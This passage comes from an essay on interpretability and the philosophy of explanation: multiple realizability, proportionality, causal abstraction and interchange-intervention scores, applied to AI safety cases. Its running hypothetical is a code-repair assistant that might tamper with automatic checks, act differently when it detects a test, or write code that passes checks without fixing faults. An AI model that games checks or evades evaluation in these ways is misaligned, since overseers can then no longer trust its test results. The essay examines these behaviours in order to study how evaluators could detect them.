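For a 90% probability and a lead of a tenth of the maximum score, five frequencies are enough when n is 59, and eight are enough when n is 3,481 (59 squared).

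The experiments fit this account fairly well. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing the neurons' values with fitted combinations of sine waves left accuracy intact over a wide range of training conditions. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainder sets, as expected if they compute something close to the real theorem. One exception is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable placement of the numbers, which learn about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding depth or a trainable placement reduces the number so much.

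Clock and pizza networks therefore have the same mechanism when described by frequencies and neighbourhoods, but not when described by how they combine two points on a circle. Both descriptions are correct, but the more abstract one omits the factor by which pizza scores shrink, and that factor determines which sums a pizza network with only one circle gets wrong.

Some of the same researchers now dispute the lower-level difference as well. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of trained networks, along with the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues released. In the first layer after attention, both kinds of model arranged pairs of inputs in nearly the same disc, the shape that averaging produces. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

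If they are right, the two kinds of network differ less than their names suggest, but some difference remains to explain. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. Their pizza network got 0.17 and their clock network got 0.85.

Mechanisms can also be similar to different degrees. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their internal states using a measure that is high when two networks are hard to tell apart. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged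 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Whether two sorting networks count as having the same mechanism therefore depends on how fine a difference one cares about.

Even networks that use the same algorithm can differ in important ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. By changing the training method, they produced networks that did modular addition with the same wave-based algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. One kind effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer and reached 99.8% test accuracy, while the other used about 254 and reached 97.6%.

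When the researchers removed the most damaging neuron at each step, the concentrated network fell below 50% accuracy after losing 23 neurons, and the spread-out network after losing 61. The concentrated network also learned subtraction more than twice as fast, largely because it had nearly unused neurons available for the new task. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the two networks are arguably one realization of addition, since the difference between them hardly matters to how they add. But they are two realizations if the function includes surviving damage or keeping the same behaviour after further training. A safety case that covers further training, like the imaginary one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, would have to account for this difference.

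### Several mechanisms in one model

A language model can also handle different examples of the same task in different ways. One much-studied task is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that determine where attention heads attend in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

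If the sentence begins "Bob and Ann", the recipient is the second name in the pair. Four heads mark it as the second item, and a later head copies it to the output. If the sentence begins "Ann and Bob", this cue doesn't help, and the same later head uses more general signs of repeated structure. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names. A language model generated the descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the circuits also fell into separate groups when the descriptions weren't used.

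Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied four tasks in three models. They wrote variants of each task that differed in complexity, wording or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested whether that circuit also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits reproduced the behaviour on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

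In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a fidelity score of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. The circuits in those seven pairs still shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for pairs that carried over both ways.

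There is also evidence of shared mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produces words related to cities when the task is to name a country's capital, whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. These studies all cover models much smaller than those now on sale, so it is unknown how common separate mechanisms are in current products.

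A circuit can have a high fidelity score whether the model uses one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues built a single circuit from an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears to handle differently. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits built for each task alone. But the arithmetic-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than having no circuit at all. An evaluator who saw only the combined circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model handles all the questions the same way.

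### Whether a safety claim can ignore the mechanism

Suppose the repair assistant's developer argues that never tampering is a functional property, because it concerns only what the assistant does, and that many mechanisms could produce it. The developer concludes that evaluators don't need to know which mechanism the assistant has.

The developer is right that if the assistant never tampers on any job within the scope, the safety claim holds whatever mechanism it uses. But the 300 clean jobs are also consistent with mechanisms that tamper on other jobs. The developer uses "many mechanisms" to mean those that never tamper, while the evidence only narrows the possibilities to those that did not tamper in the tests.

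Suppose an evaluator tests the clock and pizza algorithms for addition modulo 12, each with a single frequency, using only the numbers 0 to 5. None of the 36 input pairs are exactly opposite (6 apart), and both algorithms get them all right. On the full set of 144 pairs, the clock is always right, but the pizza has no answer for the 12 opposite pairs. Repeating the original 36 tests would not reveal this difference.

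Trained networks can differ in the same way, and by more. Sager and colleagues trained networks on 60% of the possible sums modulo 31 and held back the rest. All learned the training sums perfectly. Most training methods eventually produced networks that also answered the held-back sums correctly, but with four methods, accuracy on those sums was still close to zero after 15,000 passes through the training data. An evaluator who tested only the training sums would have given both groups a perfect score.

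A measure calculated from the weights did separate the two groups, averaging 5.3 to 8.5 for methods that produced general solutions and 26 to 135 for those that didn't. But it could not predict the outcome among networks trained by the same method, so it may reflect the training method more than any one network.

The developer could reply that this is an argument for better tests, not for studying mechanisms. That is right for the addition experiments, where a few held-back sums would have exposed the problem. Better tests are harder to design for the repair assistant. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, evaluators would need test jobs that it can't tell apart from real ones, and they may not know which details give a test away. For example, more tests with the same open signals would not have exposed Santos-Grueiro's modified Llama model.

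Kim's point about jade applies here. The tests are evidence about untested jobs only if the same mechanism handles those jobs, or if the mechanisms that handle them also avoid tampering. Rai and colleagues' results make this a problem for people who study mechanisms too. An engineer who correctly explains how the assistant repairs short programs may have learned little about how it repairs long ones. After inspecting the mechanism on tested jobs, the engineer still has to ask whether it also handles untested ones.

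The developer's argument does succeed in some cases. Anyone can check all 144 sums modulo 12, and after that it makes no difference to the answers whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. An outside restriction can also make the argument succeed. If the software around the repair assistant reliably blocks changes to the files that contain the automatic checks, the assistant cannot tamper by editing them, whatever its mechanism. As with shells and banknotes, something outside the realizers makes them behave alike. But the restriction covers only that form of tampering, and an assistant could still write code that passes the checks without fixing the fault.

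If evaluators can't test exhaustively or rely on an outside restriction, they still don't need to know the whole mechanism. They need to rule out the mechanisms that would have passed the tests but would tamper on some customers' jobs. For the repair assistant, the most important question may be whether anything that responds to signs of testing also affects the choice to tamper. If nothing does, the evaluators can leave much of the remaining detail unexplained, provided it is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that varying it would not change the outcome.

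## How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers have tried to turn the idea of leaving out irrelevant detail into a rule for choosing between levels of abstraction, and much of the debate has been about an example involving a pigeon.

### Yablo's pigeon

Proportionality is the idea that an explanation should cite all the detail that makes a difference to the outcome, and no more. Stephen Yablo introduced the example of a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no other colour, in *Mental Causation* (1992). If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, one can say that it pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red. Yablo preferred "red" because the exact shade made no difference.

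Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, agrees that "red" is better but gives a different reason. On his account, one variable causes another if an outside intervention on the first would, in at least some cases, change the second. By that standard, the scarlet colour caused the pecking, since replacing scarlet with blue would have prevented it. But this claim omits that crimson would have worked just as well. So Woodward defines proportionality by comparing explanations. Other things being equal, we should prefer the one that more fully represents how the outcome depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that doesn't exist. Explanations can therefore be more or less proportional.

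This definition is more permissive than Yablo's idea. A chart that lists every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it is far longer than it needs to be, but it represents the dependence as fully as "red" does, so Woodward counts the two as equally good. An earlier version of the definition would have ruled the chart out, because it required every difference in the cause to go with a difference in the effect. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected that a quantity might have the same effect at two values, say 3 and 22, and still be a perfectly good cause. Without that condition, proportionality allows a coarse description but does not require one. An evaluator can therefore describe a model neuron by neuron, provided that the description shows how the behaviour depends on the neurons.

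Woodward compares only explanations that someone has produced, and most people who say that the weights contain the full explanation have no such explanation to offer. A developer with a file of weights is in the same position as Richard Feynman in the mid-1950s, when he remarked that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Perhaps the explanation followed from that theory in principle, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for working it out.

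### Explanations that are too general

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality leads to explanations with almost no content. The argument against Woodward's earlier definition starts with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so this variable matches the outcome perfectly, and the definition gives no reason to prefer "red". The obvious remedy is to require that an explanation cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or would not peck. "Red or not red" covers every colour, not just scarlet and cyan.

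But other things besides colours make pigeons peck. Suppose this one also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum electrically. "It saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a shock" then covers even more circumstances, so it counts as the best explanation. Franklin-Hall calls this problem "explanatory hypoxia", because an explanation this abstract specifies far too little about what happened. By the same rule, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, but would have to cite foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

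Franklin-Hall argues that looking for a balance between coverage and stability doesn't help. A causal claim is more stable if it holds in a wider range of background circumstances. The long list is less stable than "red", since it needs light for the target to work, moving air for the smell of food to work, and so on. But one can write these conditions into the list: "red and well lit, or food with the air moving", and so on for the rest. The resulting list has no exceptions only because it sorts all possible circumstances into those in which the pigeon pecks and those in which it doesn't. It is no better than the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people drowsy because it has the power to cause sleep.

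Safety arguments can also fail this way. A developer might say that the repair assistant doesn't tamper because it is aligned. If "aligned" means only that the assistant is in one of the internal states that lead to honest repairs, the explanation is fully general and useless.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. If we know that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, we can infer that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking. The long list doesn't support this inference, because it leaves open that the pigeon pecked because it was tickled. It even suggests that stopping the tickling might have helped, though nobody was tickling the pigeon. The list covers more possibilities than "red" does, but it loses information that "red"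 provides.

Moving from "scarlet" to "red" loses nothing of this kind. A target has one colour at a time, so changing it from scarlet to cyan also stops it from being red. The tickling, by contrast, can vary independently of the colour. Blanchard concludes that an explanation should generalise over alternatives that exclude each other, but not over factors that can vary separately. Suppose Suzy broke a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have been enough. Saying that she threw the rock faster than 3 metres per second is better than giving the exact speed, but saying that either she did that or a bomb went off is worse.

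This is a good answer for the pigeon, but it depends on knowing which factors are separate. A critic could split "a red target" into "a red tile, or a red shirt", and so on, which can vary independently, so the rule seems to count against "red" as well. Blanchard replies that the phrase refers to the particular object that the pigeon saw. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, still reports a worry that the criterion would treat many ordinary causes as lumps. Common sense usually tells us which factors are separate in the case of pigeons and windows, but it helps much less inside a neural network. A feature that researchers label "looks like a test" might be one factor or several, such as an odd file name and an implausible date.

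The reply also applies only to explanations of single events. In a footnote, Blanchard accepts that a list of every possible cause is a perfectly appropriate answer to the general question "Why do pigeons peck?" This matters because most safety claims are general. An investigator who wants to know why the assistant tampered with a check last Tuesday should follow Blanchard and look for the factor whose change would have prevented it. A developer who claims that the assistant will not tamper over the next six months has to consider every route to tampering, since missing one could make the claim false.

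For general claims, Woodward's own answer to Franklin-Hall is more useful. It keeps the whole list but treats each item as a separate variable. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red targets but doesn't affect its response to tickling. One can represent this with separate variables for colour and tickling, but not with the single variable "red or tickled". Similarly, an engineer who has blocked one route to tampering needs to know which others are still open.

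### Two ways to make an explanation more stable

Stability is still worth having, even if it can't answer Franklin-Hall's objection to proportionality. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two ways of increasing it. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and a carrier goes bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping holds only for carriers who can afford the sport and live near a place that offers it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking is broader, and so more stable, because it also holds for carriers who drive recklessly instead.

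The other way is to name a condition on which the effect depends. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is a fairly unstable claim, because low-density cholesterol is a major risk factor and high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. Replacing "cholesterol" with "low-density cholesterol" makes clear when to expect the harm, which Blanchard and colleagues call guidance. It doesn't extend the claim to new cases, since the low-density kind was already causing the harm. A broad claim such as "the assistant behaves well in most situations" is less useful to an evaluator than one that states what the good behaviour depends on.

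Averages can hide such conditions. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two causal relationships can be equally strong on average even though one holds throughout a population and the other holds strongly in some groups and not at all in others. Similarly, a 1% failure rate could mean that a system fails 1% of the time on every kind of job, or that it fails 20% of the time on a kind that makes up 5% of its jobs and never on the rest.

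### Conditional irrelevance

Total cholesterol is too coarse a variable for predicting heart disease, because two people with the same total can face very different risks. Temperature is also coarse, but it is detailed enough to help predict the pressure of a gas. Giving the exact state of a gas takes six numbers for every molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum, which can easily come to more than 10^24 numbers. Yet once the temperature and volume of a given quantity of gas are fixed, rearranging its molecules in ways consistent with those values almost never changes the pressure.

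Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. The fine and coarse variables both affect the outcome when nothing else is fixed. But once an intervention fixes the coarse variables, further changes in the fine ones make no difference. This is a much stronger condition than multiple realizability. Total cholesterol, for example, has many realizers but fails the condition, because it matters which of them a patient has.

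Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the outcome being explained. Woodward notes that physicists need quantum mechanics, not just temperature and pressure, to explain a gas's specific heat (the energy needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree). Similarly, some details of the assistant's network might not affect whether it tampers but still affect whether it leaks a customer's data.

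A neural network may have no useful coarse variables. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, describe "model chaos", in which an engineer could not model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. They say physics avoids this because what happens at one scale is largely separate from what happens at others. There is no general reason to expect the same separation in a neural network, since training rewards good outputs rather than separation of scales.

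### A test for leaving out detail

With a scope and a tolerance added, Woodward's definition becomes a test that an evaluator could apply. Let Z be a coarse variable, Y an outcome, R the scope and e the largest difference that the evaluator is willing to ignore. Z suffices for Y over R, within e, if

|P(Y | m₁, r) − P(Y | m₂, r)| ≤ e

for every setting r in R and every pair of fine states m₁ and m₂ that have the same value of Z. Here P(Y | m, r) is the probability of Y when someone puts the system in fine state m and setting r.

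In this hypothetical example, a component of the repair assistant registers the rule against tampering at the start of each job. Z is whether the component has registered the rule. The component could be A, which keeps the rule available throughout the conversation, or B, which gradually loses it as text accumulates. The evaluators know that the rule is registered, but not which component the assistant has, and they have tested only short conversations.

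| | Chance of tampering in tested settings | Chance of tampering in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 1% | 1% |
| Component B | 1% | 20% |
| Difference | 0 points | 19 points |

The coarse description Z is sufficient over the tested settings, with a tolerance of half a percentage point. The assistant's chance of tampering there is 1% whichever component it has, which just meets the limit of one job in 100. Z therefore supports a claim about short conversations. It can't support a claim that also covers long ones, because the same value of Z is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% chance of tampering.

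The developer could narrow the scope, for example by ending every conversation before it becomes long. Or it could add to the description whether the component keeps the rule. Adding this one distinction is like dividing cholesterol into two kinds, and requires far less detail than describing every neuron. The new description would mix a coarse fact about the assistant with a finer one about a component. Woodward sees nothing wrong with such mixtures, and expects that many psychological explanations would improve if they included some facts about the brain.

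Passing the test doesn't show that a system is safe. If both components had a 20% chance of tampering in long conversations, Z would suffice over the wider scope, but the assistant would still be dangerous. The test compares different fine states in the same setting, so passing it lets an evaluator apply a result from one component to the other, but not from short conversations to long ones.

Even carrying a result between components requires more testing. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant, Z keeps its old value, and the developer wants to reuse the old test results. If the old version tampered at a rate of at most p, the new version's rate on the same mix of jobs is at most p + e. The 300 clean jobs rule out rates above about 1%, so they leave no room for e if the limit is 1%. The old version would have needed about 600 clean jobs to allow for an e of half a percentage point.

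### Scope, attackers and repair

The right level of abstraction for a system can't be chosen until someone specifies the claim, including its scope and the rate of the outcome it tolerates. A detail that adds one in a million to the probability of an outcome is negligible if the limit is one in 100, but that detail alone exceeds the limit tenfold if the limit is one in ten million, as in the imaginary safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Claims about catastrophes may therefore need much more detail than claims about everyday faults, even for the same model.

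A description can also be partly autonomous, meaning that it can omit most lower-level detail but not all of it. Woodward treats complete irrelevance of the fine variables as a limiting case. Short of that, they might be irrelevant for almost all their values, or only for the values likely to occur, or they might account for only a little of the variation in the outcome. In the constructed example, suppose one conversation in twenty is long. Component B then tampers on 1.95% of jobs overall, compared with 1% for component A. A company that cared only about the total number of incidents, and would ignore a difference of one percentage point, could treat the components as equivalent, but a customer who always has long conversations could not.

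Attackers make the weaker forms of irrelevance much less reassuring. Someone who wants component B to tamper can make every conversation long and raise the rate from 1.95% to 20%. "Almost all values" is good enough for a gas because nobody arranges the molecules to defeat the gas laws. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* mentions a physically possible case in which a red target also ejects a particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon. A psychologist can ignore that possibility, but an attacker would look for it. A claim about deliberate misuse should therefore cover the worst settings and internal states that an attacker can bring about. It need not cover every possible state, since a customer who can only type messages can't set the network's activations at will.

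A level of abstraction that is good for prediction may be poor for repair. The same survey discusses a coin whose value reliably predicts the sound it makes when it hits the floor, because coins of that value have a particular size and shape. If the government declared the coin worth twice as much, it would sound the same. Similarly, "careless in long conversations" is a good predictor of when component B will fail, but an engineer couldn't work out from it what to change.

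Repair may also require explanations at more than one level at once. Blanchard discusses a group of four islands where someone wants to cross every bridge exactly once and return to the start. This is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges. If two islands do, an engineer who wants to make the walk possible has to know which two, so the general rule is not specific enough. But the engineer needs the rule too, because removing one bridge from each of those islands could leave the other two with odd numbers. Similarly, an engineer who knows only which component of a model caused an incident could create a new fault while fixing it.

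The coarser level is sometimes better for changing behaviour. Franklin-Hall considers a proposal by the philosopher John Campbell to prefer variables that people can already control. Talking to someone is usually an easier way to change what they do than altering their neurons. If a reminder halfway through the conversation stops component B from losing the rule, the developer can fix the problem without changing the weights, but would still have to check that the reminder works throughout the scope.

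### Whether the test is circular

Showing that fine detail makes no difference apparently requires knowing what that detail does. If so, evaluators could justify a coarse description only once they knew enough not to need it. Reasoning about levels in the abstract doesn't help, because whether one may neglect a factor is, according to Woodward, "always an empirical issue".

People have nevertheless justified coarse descriptions with very little lower-level knowledge. Robert Boyle related the pressure of air to its volume in the 1660s, long before anyone could describe its molecules. The molecules were arranged differently each time he repeated a measurement, so he was testing the relation across many arrangements without knowing it. People can also notice that a coarse description fails before they know the lower-level details. If patients with the same total cholesterol, and otherwise alike,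 have very different rates of heart disease, a doctor can infer that the total omits something before learning that there are two kinds of cholesterol.

An evaluator could sample realizers by collecting many fine states with the same value of Z and comparing their outcomes. If 300 randomly chosen realizers all behaved acceptably, that would rule out a share of bad ones above about 1%, as with the 300 clean jobs. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks to do this, but no one is going to train a leading commercial model 300 times. Sampling different internal states of one model by giving it different jobs costs less, but the jobs then differ in other ways too. A random sample also gives little protection against an attacker who can pick out the rare bad case.

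The number of trials needed to compare two realizers depends on the size of the difference between them. Fourteen long conversations would give a better than 95% chance of catching component B tampering at least once. An evaluator would need roughly 7,700 trials of each component to reliably tell a 1% rate from a 1.5% rate. Large differences therefore take few trials to detect, and the evaluator's main difficulty is thinking to test long conversations at all. Some knowledge of how the components work could suggest that test.

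A bound avoids the need to compare fine states one by one. For example, if software blocks at least 99 in 100 attempts to change the automatic checks, the chance of successful tampering by that route is at most 1% for every fine state, so it can't differ by more than one percentage point between any two of them. But the developer has to establish that figure for every kind of attempt, including those designed to get past the software. Mathematical bounds on the network itself would have to allow for the worst combination of internal states, and may be too loose to be useful.

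The most direct evidence comes from interventions, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's use of the voltage clamp. Researchers can intervene similarly on a neural network by holding Z fixed, replacing other parts of the internal state with values from a different input, and checking whether the output changes. This reveals more than observation alone because it separates factors that normally vary together.

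Such experiments cover only the replacements researchers try, and some replacements may put the network into states it would never reach in use. Researchers also have to know which internal states correspond to each value of Z before they can hold Z fixed. So the objection is right that a coarse description can't always be justified without examining lower-level details. But finding Z in the network and testing whether the rest matters is a much smaller task than explaining everything the network does.

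## When a simplified description is true of a network

Finding a coarse variable in a network is difficult because a large network has so many activations that some will track almost any variable for irrelevant reasons. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, for example, a few transistors tracked the brightness of a pixel.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of when a description much simpler than a network's weights is true of the network, rather than just plausible. To test a description, researchers treat it and the network as two causal models, make corresponding changes to both, and check whether the results match. They can apply this test more strictly to networks than to brains or economies because they can read and overwrite every activation exactly.

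### Swapping a value inside a network

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The hypothesis also places S somewhere in the network, such as in a group of neurons in a middle layer. Correct sums are poor evidence for the hypothesis, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers. An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by copying the value of S from one calculation into another.

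1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 1, 5), and record the activations at the location of S. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 5.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations and let the calculation continue.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. In the simple model S is now 5 and c is still 3, so the output should be 8.

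Neither input adds up to 8, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Most other hypotheses about the location predict something else:

| What the location holds | Value inserted from (4, 1, 5) | Predicted output on (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | none | 6 |
| a | 4 | 9 |
| c | 5 | 8 |
| a + b | 5 | 8 |
| b + c | 6 | 7 |
| a + b + c | 10 | 10 |

An output of 8 rules out most of these, but the location might still hold c, which happens to equal a + b in both inputs. Changing the source input to (4, 1, 6) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the output should still be 8 if the location holds S but 9 if it holds c. Researchers therefore need to run many swaps, on inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

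A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions always have matching effects:

translation of (network on input x after intervention i) = simple model on input x after the matching intervention

An alignment map specifies which internal states of the network correspond to which variables of the simple model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under such a map doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable its own, non-overlapping part of the network.

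Networks often spread a variable over several neurons, so the map may have to combine them. Suppose one neuron holds a and another holds b. Neither neuron holds S, but one can describe the pair by their sum, which is S, and their difference. On (1, 2, 3) the sum is 3 and the difference is −1, and on (4, 1, 5) they are 5 and 3. To swap the second input's S into the run on the first, one replaces the sum with 5, keeps the difference at −1 and converts back, which sets the neurons to 2 and 3. The network then adds these to the third number, 3, and outputs 8.

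Researchers don't know in advance which combination of neurons to use in a real network, so they commonly look for one with distributed alignment search. This method adjusts the alignment map until the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's predictions as closely as possible. Because the search adjusts the map to improve the match, researchers have to measure the match on pairs of inputs not used in the search.

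### What a score of 0.94 leaves unexplained

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. A score of 1 means that every prediction held. A score of 0.94 means that 6% of the predictions failed, but the score doesn't show which ones or why.

The success rate for swaps is an average, so the failures may be concentrated in one kind of input. If a network handles 3% of inputs by a different mechanism, and a swap fails whenever the base or the source is one of them, about 6% of swaps will fail (1 − 0.97² = 0.059). For the repair assistant, that 3% could be exactly the jobs on which it tampers.

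The score also has to be compared with the score a false hypothesis would get. Suppose the variable is whether a job looks like a test, and 97% of the jobs in the sample do. Two jobs picked at random will then have the same value about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942). Under the simple model, swapping equal values changes nothing, so a location with no effect on the output would score 0.94. The problem is much smaller in the addition example, because with numbers from 1 to 10, only 6.7% of random pairs of inputs have the same value of a + b.

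Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then looked for the separate numbers, the sums of two and the total at each of its 12 layers. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, every informative hypothesis was only partly accurate. The sum of the first two numbers scored better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

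The hypothesis that a location holds the total scored perfectly at every layer. But it means only that the location carries whatever determines the answer, and doesn't explain how the network computes the answer. An explanation can therefore score perfectly even if it has almost no content.

### What good scores have made possible

Pîslar and colleagues deal with partial scores by combining simple models that each cover only some of the inputs. They call a combination stronger if it leaves fewer inputs to the uninformative model. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, none of the individual models they compared could cover more than half of the inputs with a perfect score. Two combinations covered 75% and 88%.

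This is more useful to an evaluator than an average because it identifies the inputs that the explanation doesn't cover. However, the researchers decided which model covered which input by checking which swaps had succeeded. They could do this because they could list every input, but nobody can list every job that customers will send to a repair assistant. A developer would need a rule that assigned new jobs to the right explanation in advance.

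*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides evidence that mechanisms found through swaps also help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In it, Huang, Tao and colleagues changed the wording, language or format of tasks given to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict when it would answer wrongly. They recorded Llama's activations on a new input at the location of a known variable and inserted them into older inputs that it had answered correctly. If the outputs did not change in the way the simple model predicted, they took this as a sign that the answer to the new input was wrong.

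One task was to work out which of two people received something. When the researchers used names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. They measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored 0.767. Their method was the best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average.

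This is probably the best reason to think that such explanations capture something that holds beyond the tested inputs. But on familiar questions from an exam covering many subjects, the method's predictions were no better than those based on the model's confidence, probably because the questions share little except their multiple-choice format. Higher interchange scores went with better predictions only up to a point. Some early-layer locations scored close to 1 but predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A repair assistant might likewise register the rule against tampering on every job, including those where it breaks the rule.

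*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method for putting statistical guarantees on the scores. The guarantees hold even if evaluators watch the results come in and stop as soon as they look good enough. Ordinary error bars aren't valid in that case, because people who check repeatedly will sometimes stop at a lucky moment. The method also lets evaluators concentrate on swaps they expect to fail and then correct for having done so.

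Asiaee's experiments show how much a score depends on the choice of swaps. The network read handwritten digits, and the candidate explanations were 12 simplified versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each kept neuron had an even chance of receiving a value from another image, the best version scored 0.69. The same version scored 0.99 when the chance was one in ten, and 64 trials were then enough to certify a score of at least 0.90. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a developer who reports a score should say which swaps produced it.

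In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited claims about circuits in seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the results are strong evidence that claims about mechanisms can be precise enough to test.

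### Many explanations for one network

A perfect score is less reassuring because more than one explanation can achieve it. Suppose the network with one neuron for a and another for b also has a third neuron for c, and adds all three in a single step. Swapping the sum of the first two neurons gives exactly the outputs that "a + b first" predicts. Swapping the sum of the last two does the same for "b + c first", and swapping the sum of the first and third does the same for "a + c first". All three hypotheses score 1, although the network never computes a partial sum.

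*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

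The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. This produced 159 mappings with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

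Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, so the totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. But this overlap can't explain why two different algorithms both scored perfectly.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction was statistically significant only up to four gates.

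The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks on toy tasks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But a language model has to use its neurons for many more things than telling two digits apart, so there might be far fewer explanations for any one behaviour.

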